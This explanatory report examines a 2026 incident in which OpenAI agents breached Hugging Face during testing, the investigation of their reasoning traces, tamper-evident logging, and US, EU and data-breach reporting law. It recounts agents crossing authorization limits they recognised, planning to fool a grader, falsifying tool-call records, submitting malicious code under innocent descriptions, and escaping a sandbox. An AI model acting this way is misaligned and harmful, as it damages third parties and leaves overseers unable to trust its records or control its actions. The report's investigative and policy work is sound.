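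The investigators therefore used AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading. The model searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face, deceiving people or trying to alert a human. It explained the context of each passage it flagged and scored the passage's importance from 1 to 5. Other agents followed up on the highest-scoring passages and wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators read selected passages themselves and checked what they could.

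The paper reports that using AI agents to analyze transcripts sometimes went badly. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to side with whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to a private Hugging Face project under an innocent description, and the summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

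Another problem was that GPT-5.6 Sol, which analyzed the transcripts, was one of the two models that had carried out the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it lied in its analysis, but they doubt they would have caught it if it had. Using another developer's model would have avoided this problem, but it would have meant showing the transcripts to a competitor.

Despite these problems, the investigators say they could not have done the work in the time available without AI help. Anyone who asks for traces from an incident of this size will face the same choice between using AI and taking longer, and will need a large computing budget as well as permission to read them.

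### What the agents wanted

The reasoning traces changed the explanation of why the agents attacked. In July, OpenAI had said the agents were looking for the solutions to a test. Hugging Face reached a similar view from its own records. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do, according to Fortune (2026).

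Wijk and colleagues found that most agents entered Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automated grader, which they believed would read their transcripts and reject any answer reached in the wrong way. The agents had read the research paper that describes the test, and had already discovered how to work out the answers to their tasks. OpenAI had not set up any such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

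Server logs could not have shown that mistaken belief, and it matters for prevention. If the agents had been trying only to get the answers, hiding the answers better might have been enough.

The figures behind this finding are less certain than the finding itself. The analysis agents labelled the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. They found that 97 were interested in the grader, 89 were looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 wanted to help other agents. They judged the grader to be the main motive for about 60 agents, and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30. The investigators had no time to check the labels closely, and they note that these two motives often overlapped. OpenAI's August report still describes an attempt to find or steal solutions, so the companies' accounts do not fully agree.

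The evidence that agents knew they were exceeding their authorization is more direct. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged the limit and then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

These records show that responsibility was shared. People at OpenAI set impossible tasks and let an earlier run continue after an alert. A flaw in the internal server let the agents reach the internet. The agents then recognised a limit and crossed it. OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment (making models behave as their makers intend) as of security.

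The agreed scope did not allow the outsiders to examine how the models came to behave this way, OpenAI's safeguards, or its handling of the incident. OpenAI's own review found that the models cheated and probed the surrounding systems more as training went on, and were sometimes rewarded for it, but nobody independent has confirmed this. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent investigations to trace misbehaviour back to particular training runs. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower inquiries could establish the basic facts sooner.

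OpenAI could also remove any information from the investigators' report that was not already public, and it allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the private version. The investigators paraphrased others and stated that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also admitted that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders had affected some drafting decisions. Commenting on the copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* on the discussion site LessWrong, one reader called the terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted the access that American air accident investigators have. The criticism is reasonable, but the report discloses its terms, so readers can at least judge how far to trust it.

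### Where the record can mislead

A model generates its reasoning trace as text, just as it generates its answer, so the reasons it writes down may not be the ones that caused its actions. The wholesaler's agent wrote that the spreadsheet needed a price. It may have filled one in because its training rewarded complete spreadsheets and never rewarded leaving a cell blank when the value was unknown, and its trace would not necessarily mention that. In the July case, the evidence about training came from OpenAI's review of millions of past runs, which an outsider with only the July traces would not have.

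An agent's reasoning is more convincing when its later actions match it. The July agents wrote openly about deceiving the grader and then built tools to do it. Wijk and colleagues found no agent trying to disguise its reasoning from the grader, and are not sure why. Agents might write less openly if training taught them that someone would read and judge their reasoning.

Rerunning an agent to check a cause rarely reproduces the original event. Models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same instruction can lead to different actions. The agent's surroundings also change. By the time anyone investigates the wholesaler's agent, the supplier's price page will probably be working again. In the July case, even OpenAI's researchers could not rerun the main model, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

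Rerunning a test can measure how often a model does something, but rare behaviour takes many runs to measure. In Anthropic's review of its old tests, break-ins occurred in about one run in 23,500. If an investigator repeated a comparable test 1,000 times and the true rate was the same, there would be only a 4 per cent chance of seeing even one break-in, so finding none would prove little.

Reruns are more useful for comparing two set-ups. After the breach, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task. It found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the harness and system prompt from OpenAI's public products. This suggests that the bare test set-up contributed a good deal to the breach. OpenAI reported this figure itself and called some of these experiments preliminary.

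Agents can also falsify the record. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained tool calls whose recorded command or result was false. The investigators found only small, obvious experiments, such as a command that appeared to return a different word from the one it should have, but they could not rule out subtler cases. OpenAI's report says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the joint report unless OpenAI was referring to different logs. The joint report's account is safer to rely on because it gives specific examples from the transcripts that OpenAI supplied.

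Other parts of the record disappeared by accident. When a test machine reset itself, it could erase the latest part of the agent's transcript, and most transcripts were missing some activity.

Sometimes nobody has a trace. A developer may have agreed with a business customer not to keep the text that passes through its service, often for good privacy reasons. If the wholesaler had such an agreement and its own program kept no log, the supplier's server log would be the only evidence of the visit, and there would be no trace to share even if sharing were mandatory.

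### How a log can show tampering

Tamper-evident logging lets an investigator detect changes made to a log after the event. It relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and with a good function, finding a different text with the same fingerprint is practically impossible.

1. The harness writes an entry in the log and calculates its fingerprint.
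2. For the next entry, the harness calculates a fingerprint from the new text and the previous fingerprint together. Each fingerprint therefore depends on everything before it.
3. Every minute or so, the harness sends the latest fingerprint to an outsider, such as an auditor, who stores it with the time of arrival.
4. After an incident, an investigator recalculates the whole chain from the log and compares the result with the auditor's copy.

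A toy version is simple enough to check by hand. Each letter has a value, with a as 1, b as 2 and so on, and an entry's total is the sum of its letters. Each new fingerprint is the previous one multiplied by 3, plus the entry's total, cut to the last two digits. The first entry uses zero as the previous fingerprint. In this example, the wholesaler's log has four one-word entries, and somebody later changes "login" to "reload" to hide the visit.

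| Entry | Letter total | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| search | 54 | 04 | 04 |
| login, changed to reload | 57, changed to 55 | 69 | 67 |
| save | 47 | 54 | 48 |

The third fingerprint changes from 3 × 4 + 57 = 69 to 3 × 4 + 55 = 67. The change carries through to the last fingerprint, although nobody touched the last entry. If the auditor has 54 as the last fingerprint and the log now gives 48, somebody has altered the log.

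The auditor's copy is essential because, without it, a person or agent in control of the log could alter an entry and recalculate every later fingerprint, and the log would still look consistent. The auditor learns nothing about the wholesaler's business from the number 54, so a company can send out fingerprints all year without disclosing any trace. The toy function has only a hundred possible fingerprints, so a forger could soon find another word that fits, whereas commonly used hash functions have about 10^77.

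OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights on the server that held it. The July investigators thought it unlikely that agents had changed or deleted messages, but could not rule it out. If OpenAI had used this method and sent out a fingerprint of the board's contents every day, comparing the copy with those fingerprints would have shown whether anyone had altered the earlier messages.

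The chain would not have caught the falsified tool calls, because the entries were already false when the harness recorded them and the chain would have preserved them unchanged. To catch them, an investigator needs a record from somewhere the agent could not reach, such as a separate network monitor or the victim's own server.

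## Do today's AI laws require a report?

OpenAI voluntarily published its account of the July breach of Hugging Face, and it set the terms on which outsiders read the traces. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had already passed laws on AI incidents. The state laws probably did not require a report of this breach. The EU's rules probably did, although OpenAI could have disputed this. The United States has no federal statute, only demands from the White House. None of these rules requires a developer to warn the organisation its agent broke into.

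### One definition in three states

California passed its law, SB 53, in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 later copied its definition of a reportable event almost word for word.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places the duty on a "frontier developer", a company that has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later rounds of training. The model need not be on sale, so an unreleased research model can qualify. The developer must report any "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

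- Theft or tampering: somebody gains unauthorised access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
- Catastrophic harm: harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- Loss of control: the developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- Deception: the model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a manner that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

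A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

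New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to a law firm's client note, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The reporting rules are in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, and the start date is in the State Assembly's companion bill, *A. 9449*. Illinois followed on 6 July, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), ten days before Hugging Face announced the breach. The Illinois details below come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

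| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Reporting clock | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Deciding that an incident has occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe so | Learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same | The same |
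| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| First anonymised summary of reports | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

SB 53 specifies no start date, so it took effect on 1 January 2026 under California's default rule for new statutes. It was the only one of the three laws in force when OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face, and it still is in early December.

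The required report is very short. It gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The states' reporting forms must also include a question about whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. A developer that learns more afterwards may file an amended report but does not have to. A company could therefore comply with a single paragraph written before it understood the cause.

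The public cannot obtain these reports, because all three laws exempt them from freedom of information requests. State officials may share them with other parts of government, including federal agencies, after weighing trade secrets and security, but nobody has to share them with the victim.

The penalties apply only to large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, though smaller frontier developers must still report. Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalties, so an organisation in Hugging Face's position could not sue over a missing report.

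All three laws apply only to developers. If the furniture wholesaler's agent broke into a supplier's system, the wholesaler would not have to report it to the state. The UK's AI Security Institute, as the operator in its July tests, would not have to report anything either. The developers of the models it tested might have to, but only after learning what had happened.

### The Hugging Face breach under the state definition

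Arnold and Llerena applied this definition to the breach in July and concluded that the laws arguably did not cover it. Axios reported in September that the state laws do not cover what happened at Hugging Face. The evidence published in August strengthens the case for coverage, but the laws probably still do not apply to the breach.

Two of the four kinds of incident don't cover the July events. One concerns model weights, and nobody is known to have taken OpenAI's. The other is loss of control, which in ordinary language describes the events better than any other category, since OpenAI's agents got out of their sandbox and attacked a third party. But the law also requires a death or an injury, and nobody was hurt.

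Catastrophic harm is usually read as requiring harm on the scale of the definition, meaning dozens of casualties or a billion dollars in damage. One could argue instead that the risk "materialised" on a small scale. The definition of catastrophic risk includes both an unsupervised cyberattack and an escape from the developer's control, and Hugging Face certainly suffered some harm from them. The California Legislature also instructed that the act be "liberally construed to effectuate its purposes", and one stated purpose is to keep the authorities informed of emerging risks. But if any harm from a loss of control were enough, the separate loss-of-control category would have no reason to require death or injury. A court would probably prefer the usual reading, which doesn't make any category redundant.

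That leaves deception, which has several elements, and the breach has to satisfy all of them.

One requirement is that the model deceived its own developer. In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had hidden anything, since they may simply have used every available means to solve their task. The August reports largely settle this, because agents planned to fool the grader they believed was reading their transcripts, and some falsified parts of those transcripts. One agent also submitted malicious code under an innocent description, but that does not count because it deceived Hugging Face rather than OpenAI.

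The deception must also have served to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. OpenAI would have a reasonable defence, because the check that the agents guarded against did not exist, and a company can argue that a model cannot subvert monitoring that nobody built. OpenAI also maintains in its report that no tampering affected the logs its monitors see. However, developers read transcripts to learn what an agent did, and some of these transcripts were false. The sandbox was also a control, but the agents escaped it by exploiting a software flaw, and it is a stretch to call that deceptive.

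The exception for evaluations covers only a test "designed to elicit this behavior". The breach happened during a test, but Arnold and Llerena think OpenAI could not easily rely on the exception, because the test measured how well models could exploit flaws in a controlled environment and was not designed to produce an attack on a real company. The behaviour in question is deceiving the developer, which the test was not looking for, so OpenAI would not satisfy the clause by arguing that it had deliberately lowered the models' refusals to see how far they would go.

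The hardest element to establish is materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena point to the limited financial damage and the absence of injuries, and note that most improvements in AI models increase the possible consequences of an agent's actions. If greater capability were enough, every release of a more capable model would qualify.

There is also a fair case that the law did require a report. The clause concerns what the agents' behaviour demonstrates, so the modest damage in July does not settle whether it applies. The agents did two of the three things listed in the definition of catastrophic risk. Some also recognised that they lacked permission and carried on, which is evidence of how the models behave as well as what they can do. But the statute also requires a foreseeable path from conduct like this to fifty casualties or a billion dollars of damage. A regulator could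 reasonably find that such a path exists, though a developer could deny it in good faith. An attorney general suing over a missing report would have to prove every element.

The same uncertainty affects the reporting deadline. OpenAI learned on 20 July that its agents had entered Hugging Face. If it discovered a critical safety incident that day, California's deadline was 4 August. But the best evidence of deception came from the review of transcripts in August, and a company could argue that it had discovered only an ordinary security breach before then. New York and Illinois have reduced this problem by starting the reporting period once a developer has a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Under their rule, a developer with enough evidence for that belief on 20 July would have had until 23 July to report.

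Arnold and Llerena object to the whole approach on similar grounds. A developer often cannot know whether its model deceived it, or whether an event points to greater danger, until somebody has investigated. Incident reporting is supposed to produce that information, so a law should not make it a condition of reporting. Such a law also leaves the judgement to the company with the most reason to decide that nothing reportable happened.

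### Other ways in under the state laws

The breach could still have reached California's officials by another route. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. An evaluation run on a company's own machines is plainly internal use. But the duty applies only to assessments the company has made, and Arnold and Llerena warn that such a rule rewards companies for assessing less. The summaries are also confidential. New York's law lets officials share them with other government bodies, but the sharing provisions in California and Illinois mention incident reports and not these summaries. Arnold and Llerena find that omission hard to justify when the information may bear on national security.

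Companies' own promises can also become binding. A large developer must publish a safety framework, including how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and must follow it or risk a fine. If a developer's framework promised to notify victims within three days, that voluntary commitment would become enforceable. This also gives cautious legal departments a reason to write as little as possible. Illinois's version of the framework duty doesn't start until 2028.

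New York has the most room to expand its reporting rules. The New York State Assembly's text allows the new office to consider additional reporting requirements, including for information after a critical safety incident. The office could use that power to ask for a root-cause analysis or selected traces. It is less clear whether the office could lower the threshold for reporting, because the legislature defined an incident in the statute. RAISE applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York State. A model on general sale would easily meet that test, but an unreleased research model, such as the one behind most of the July attack, might not if the company kept it outside the state.

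By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. This review does not include the definition of a critical safety incident, which is the one that matters here.

### The European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, a "provider" is a company that develops a model and puts it on the European market. Article 55 adds duties for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes a model belongs to this class if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. These providers must track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and to national authorities where appropriate.

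The Act defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The list does not include cyberattacks, and Article 55 does not say how many days a company has to report. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, covers cyberattacks and sets deadlines in days.

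| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights laws | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonably likely causal link is enough, even without proof. The company must send updates at least every four weeks while the incident remains unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Under the Code, the company should also report much more than the American states require, including the chain of events, the harm and who suffered it, and an analysis of the root cause that covers the model's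 outputs and the inputs that led to them. This is fairly close to what Clément Delangue wanted to know, but the report goes to a government office, not the research community.

OpenAI signed the Code in 2025. Using stolen credentials to break into another company's production systems almost certainly counts as a serious cybersecurity breach. If so, OpenAI owed the AI Office a report by 25 July, five days after it learned whose agents were responsible.

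The best counterargument is that most of the attack ran on an unreleased research model. The Act regulates models on the market, and its preamble excludes some purely internal uses. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was already on sale, and under the Code it does not matter which model did most of the work. The argument would be much stronger if only the research model had taken part. That may well happen in a future case, because laboratories test their most capable models before release. SB 53, an American state law, would handle such a case better because it does not depend on a model being on the market.

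A company that had not signed the Code could also argue that the breach caused no "serious harm to property" and so did not meet the Act's own definition. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets, which would support this argument. At least one large developer, Meta, refused to sign in 2025.

The penalties are far heavier than in the United States. Article 55 has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce it only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents and information (which could include traces), run its own evaluations of a model, and order corrective measures. It can also impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with €20 billion in sales could be fined up to €600 million. The 25 July deadline fell before these powers began, so a fine for lateness alone seems unlikely.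 A company that still had not reported by August would be in a weaker position.

A report to European regulators would not necessarily help a victim outside Europe. OpenAI had logged the Medicare break-in by 12 August. If the Code's five-day deadline had applied, OpenAI would have had to report the break-in to the AI Office in Brussels by 17 August, more than three weeks before it wrote to Services Australia, but the AI Office would not have been obliged to pass the report on. Arnold and Llerena note that Article 78(5) of the Act lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with countries that have signed confidentiality agreements, and they would like the United States to use this provision.

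Article 73 of the EU AI Act contains a separate reporting duty for providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. Providers must normally report to national authorities within 15 days, or sooner for deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure. The EU has postponed its high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay matters little for attacks by agents, because a coding assistant or an agent that looks up timber prices is not normally a high-risk system, and neither were the agents in the 2026 cases that are described in any detail.

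### The German wiki as a test

The wiki that OpenAI's agents used as a message board is a harder case than Hugging Face, because people disagree about whether this was an attack.

SB 53 fairly clearly does not require a report here. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was a moderator's lost evenings, so only the deception category could apply. Some of its elements fit better than they do for Hugging Face. The agents were doing web research when they swapped ways around their restrictions, so OpenAI could not easily claim that it had designed a test to elicit this. But they posted on public pages, often under names that pointed to OpenAI, which makes it hard to argue that they were deceiving anyone. The hijacking of a hobby site also falls far short of a billion dollars of damage. Agents coordinating where no one is watching may still be worrying, even though the statute does not cover it.

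Whether European rules require a report depends on what counts as a serious cybersecurity breach. Lukasz Olejnik's view that the agents attempted hacking would support a report, at least if the other affected sites are treated as part of the same incident, while OpenAI's view would not. The narrower reading seems better for the posts alone, since they broke no security barrier and most people would hesitate to call the moderator's lost time serious. Any attempt to get past the site's technical limits would change that, but without the traces, outsiders cannot judge how far the agents went.

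OpenAI's report to the Commission about the wiki does not show that the company thought it had a duty to report, since it could have done so as a precaution or in answer to a question. Without the date of the report, outsiders also cannot check whether it met a five-day deadline. Confidential reporting has this weakness in general, because the public may not be able to tell when a company has complied.

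### Washington's demands

No federal statute specifically requires AI developers to report incidents. The broadcaster CNA notes in a 16 September explainer that a company may have no clear obligation to publish alarming behaviour it finds in testing. Other laws apply if an incident involves a data breach, affects investors, harms consumers or falls under an industry-specific rule, and some of these could cover an attack by an agent. The Federal Trade Commission can also pursue a company that misleads the public about the safety of its products, which might include hiding a known danger. This power allows the commission to punish concealment afterwards, but it does not set a deadline for reporting.

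The White House's framework for advanced models has not filled the gap, because it has no public reporting process. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials presented the final text to selected companies at a meeting in early August but did not let them scan or photograph it, so the companies have been working from memory since. The text also left basic matters open, including which models it covers. One source said the government's definition amounted to telling companies they would know a new frontier model when they were making one. Even if the framework had included a reporting duty, enforcing it would be hard with a definition that vague.

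In October, shortly after President Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on advanced AI, Anthropic disclosed that its model had wrongly submitted visa applications. According to Hoefer, the Force responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to remedy any harm.

The statement has no evident legal force. Hoefer mentions no statute behind it, and a White House task force cannot create a duty for private companies just by announcing one. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry, might provide a legal basis. President Biden's 2023 order on AI relied on it to make developers report safety test results, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. If his administration wanted an enforceable duty without going to Congress, it might have to use the act again,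 and companies could challenge that in court.

Companies may comply anyway, because the federal government is a large customer and they have little to gain from angering it. But the demand as Hoefer describes it is too vague to be a workable rule. "Immediately" could mean right after the event, after the company detects it or after the company understands it, and in the case of the false tip to the Philadelphia police those dates were more than two months apart. It is also unclear who should receive the disclosure, so Anthropic, which itself told the government about the visa applications, might have fully met the demand without telling the public.

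A few days later, at its first formal meeting, the Force assigned the details to Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering. He is to design a process for laboratories to flag breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. On 3 November, Hoefer still described this process as something the government was building. The incident guidance that NIST, the NSA and CISA issued the day after the meeting is voluntary. Under both efforts, information goes to federal agencies and would not necessarily reach the public or a victim.

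Meanwhile, the administration may oppose the existing reporting laws. An earlier executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warns that both the California and New York laws could conflict with this policy. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the agencies would have to persuade a court, or Congress would have to act. If either route succeeded before a federal reporting duty existed, no AI law in the United States would require a report of even the most serious incidents.

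The state laws offer a less hostile way to fit state and federal rules together. Each lets officials designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's own. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standard instead, but it breaks state law if it opts in and fails to comply. Illinois will accept a federal scheme only if it also requires independent audits, and New York requires developers to send it a copy of every report at the same time as they send it to federal authorities. If Michael's process produces a published standard that meets these conditions, state attorneys general could enforce it against developers that had opted in, even though the federal government could not.

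## Would data breach and cyber incident rules catch these attacks?

Data breach and cyber incident rules already cover some attacks by AI agents, because they apply whether the intruder is a person or a program. California's breach notification law took effect in 2003, and most large economies now have several reporting rules for hacked organisations. But these rules place the duty to report on the organisation that was hacked. In the July break-in, that was Hugging Face, which went public within days anyway. The rules required almost nothing of OpenAI, which held the agents' traces.

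### Whom the rules protect

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people whose details an organisation holds. Under Article 33, reproduced in GDPR.eu's *General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)*, the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to use the data) must notify its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A controller that does not yet have all the information may report in phases, and one that misses the deadline must explain why. It must also record every breach, including those it need not report, so that the regulator can check its decisions. If the risk to people is high, Article 34 requires the controller to tell them too, as the German lawyer Thomas Helbing's guide *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)* explains.

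All 50 US states have breach notification laws, according to CNA, but there is no general federal law. The state laws are mostly narrower than the GDPR. A typical state law covers a person's name combined with something a thief could use, such as a Social Security or bank account number.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, requires listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident to investors within four business days of deciding that it is material. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Companies may not unreasonably delay that decision.

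Other rules require organisations to tell governments about attacks that could disrupt essential services, whether or not anyone's personal details leak. In the EU, the NIS2 directive covers sectors such as energy, transport, health and cloud computing, and the DORA regulation covers banks, insurers and other financial firms. Since November 2025, reporting measures from China's internet regulator have applied to anyone who runs a network there.

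The American equivalent is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in March 2022. It left the details to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which published a proposed rule in April 2024 and then had 18 months under the statute to finish it. CISA sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October 2026, almost a year late, and the review was still under way on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* forecasts that the rule will take effect in early 2027. CISA estimated that its proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*, but none has yet had to file a report under CIRCIA.

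| Rule | Trigger | Who reports | To whom | Clock | Content | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Personal data breach, unless risk to people is unlikely | Controller | Data protection regulator; people affected if risk is high | 72 hours from awareness | Kinds and rough amounts of data, likely consequences, remedies | Up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover |
| US state laws | Unauthorised access to, or copying of, listed personal details | Business that owns the data | People affected; often the attorney general | Varies; 30 days in California | What happened, which data, how to protect oneself | Varies; mostly civil penalties |
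| SEC rule | Incident material to investors | Listed company | The public, in a filing | 4 business days from judging it material | Nature, scope, timing, likely financial effect | SEC enforcement, including fines |
| CIRCIA (not yet in force) | Substantial cyber incident | Covered organisation in 16 sectors | CISA | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours after paying a ransom | Systems affected, methods, weaknesses, suspected culprit | Subpoena, which a court can enforce |
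| NIS2 | Incident that causes, or could cause, severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others | Mainly medium and large organisations in listed sectors | National cyber authority or response team | 24 hours, 72 hours, one month | Warning, then first assessment, then root cause | National fines; the ceiling is at least €10 million or 2% of turnover for the most important organisations |
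| DORA | Major IT incident | Financial firms | Financial regulator | 4 hours from classing it as major, at most 24 from awareness; updates; final report after about a month | Effects, then cause and remedies | Set by each country |
| China's 2025 measures | "Relatively major" incident or worse, such as a leak affecting over a million people | Network operators | Sector regulator and police, or provincial internet regulator | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most others | Effects, suspected cause, clues to the attacker; full report within 30 days of handling it | Fines under the Cybersecurity Law; leniency for prompt reporters |

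The GDPR's requirements may change. On 21 October, governments agreed a negotiating position on simplifying the rules, announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to a law firm's summary, Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), controllers would have 96 hours to report a breach and would have to report only those likely to pose a high risk to people. The Council still has to negotiate with the European Parliament, and EU leaders hope to finish by the end of 2027.

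### Whose incident is it?

CIRCIA places the reporting duty on a covered organisation that "experiences" an incident, and the GDPR places it on the controller of the leaked data. This made sense when intruders were criminals, because criminals don't normally file reports and the victim was usually the only law-abiding party that knew about the attack. In November 2023 the ransomware group BlackCat did complain to the SEC that MeridianLink, a software company it had hacked, had not disclosed the attack, but the group was trying to force a payment, and the SEC's disclosure rule was still a month from taking effect.

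When an AI agent carries out an attack without being instructed to, the breached organisation and the agent's developer or operator are both law-abiding, but only the breached organisation has a duty to report, and the developer or operator holds the better evidence. Legal 500's *Responding To AI-Driven Cyber Incidents* (2026), a client alert for company lawyers, warns that the developer or operator may be liable alongside the breached organisation, which gives it a reason to be careful about what it voluntarily discloses.

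The case of the furniture wholesaler's agent, which read a supplier's customer prices using a password it had found, shows why a reporting duty on the victim suits these attacks badly. The same act was a personal data breach if the price list named self-employed carpenters, though perhaps one too minor to report, but not if it named only companies. In either case the supplier does not know about the visit, so its 72-hour reporting period has not started. The wholesaler has a full record of what happened, but none of the rules in the table requires it to warn anyone.

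The GDPR does contain a duty roughly similar to the one needed here. A processor, meaning a company that handles data on a controller's behalf, must tell the controller about a breach without undue delay, so evidence passes from the company that has it to the company that must act on it and report to the regulator. But the duty depends on an existing business relationship. The wholesaler does not handle data on the supplier's behalf, and OpenAI did not handle data on Hugging Face's behalf.

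A warning from the operator can also trigger the existing rules. *Guidelines 9/2022*, from the EU's data protection regulators (the EDPB), treats a controller as aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data, and clear evidence from an outsider is enough. If the company whose database Anthropic's models had reached was one of the two that Anthropic warned on 27 July, and the data included Europeans' personal details, its 72-hour deadline for reporting the breach would have passed around 30 July. Without the warning, the company would have had no way of knowing about its legal duty.

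### The Hugging Face breach from both sides

Hugging Face shut the intruder out on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. The company is American, but the GDPR also covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. Its duty to notify regulators depended on whether the internal datasets contained personal data. When it made the announcement, Hugging Face was still checking whether the intruder had reached partner or customer data, so the 72-hour notification period may not have begun. If it had begun, and if the company had no establishment in the EU, Hugging Face would have needed to notify a regulator in every member state where affected people lived. The EDPB revised its guidelines to make this requirement clear.

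Hugging Face has not announced anything that suggests the agents took social security or bank details, so the state laws probably did not require it to report the attack. The SEC's rule did not apply because the company had no listed shares, and CIRCIA was not in force. Hugging Face may therefore have published its report without being legally required to report to anyone.

If CIRCIA's rule had been in force and had covered Hugging Face, the company would have had to report by 16 July, assuming it recognised the incident on the day it expelled the intruder. The report would have described the affected systems, the intruder's methods and the weaknesses it used. The statute also requires any identifying information about whoever the company reasonably believes was responsible, which Hugging Face did not have until OpenAI called on 20 July. The statute requires a prompt update whenever substantial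 new information appears, so Hugging Face would then have had to name OpenAI, and its update would have been the first official record to do so.

That record might have helped others, because CISA must review each report immediately, share it with other federal agencies within 24 hours, and send anonymised warning signs to those who could use them. The recipients might have included the four other services where OpenAI's agents had entered accounts. The public could not have obtained the report under freedom of information laws, because the act's text on GovInfo exempts such reports.

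OpenAI was not the controller of Hugging Face's data, so the GDPR did not require it to report a breach of that data. The state laws bind the business that owns the records. The SEC's rule did not apply to OpenAI either, because it had no listed shares in July.

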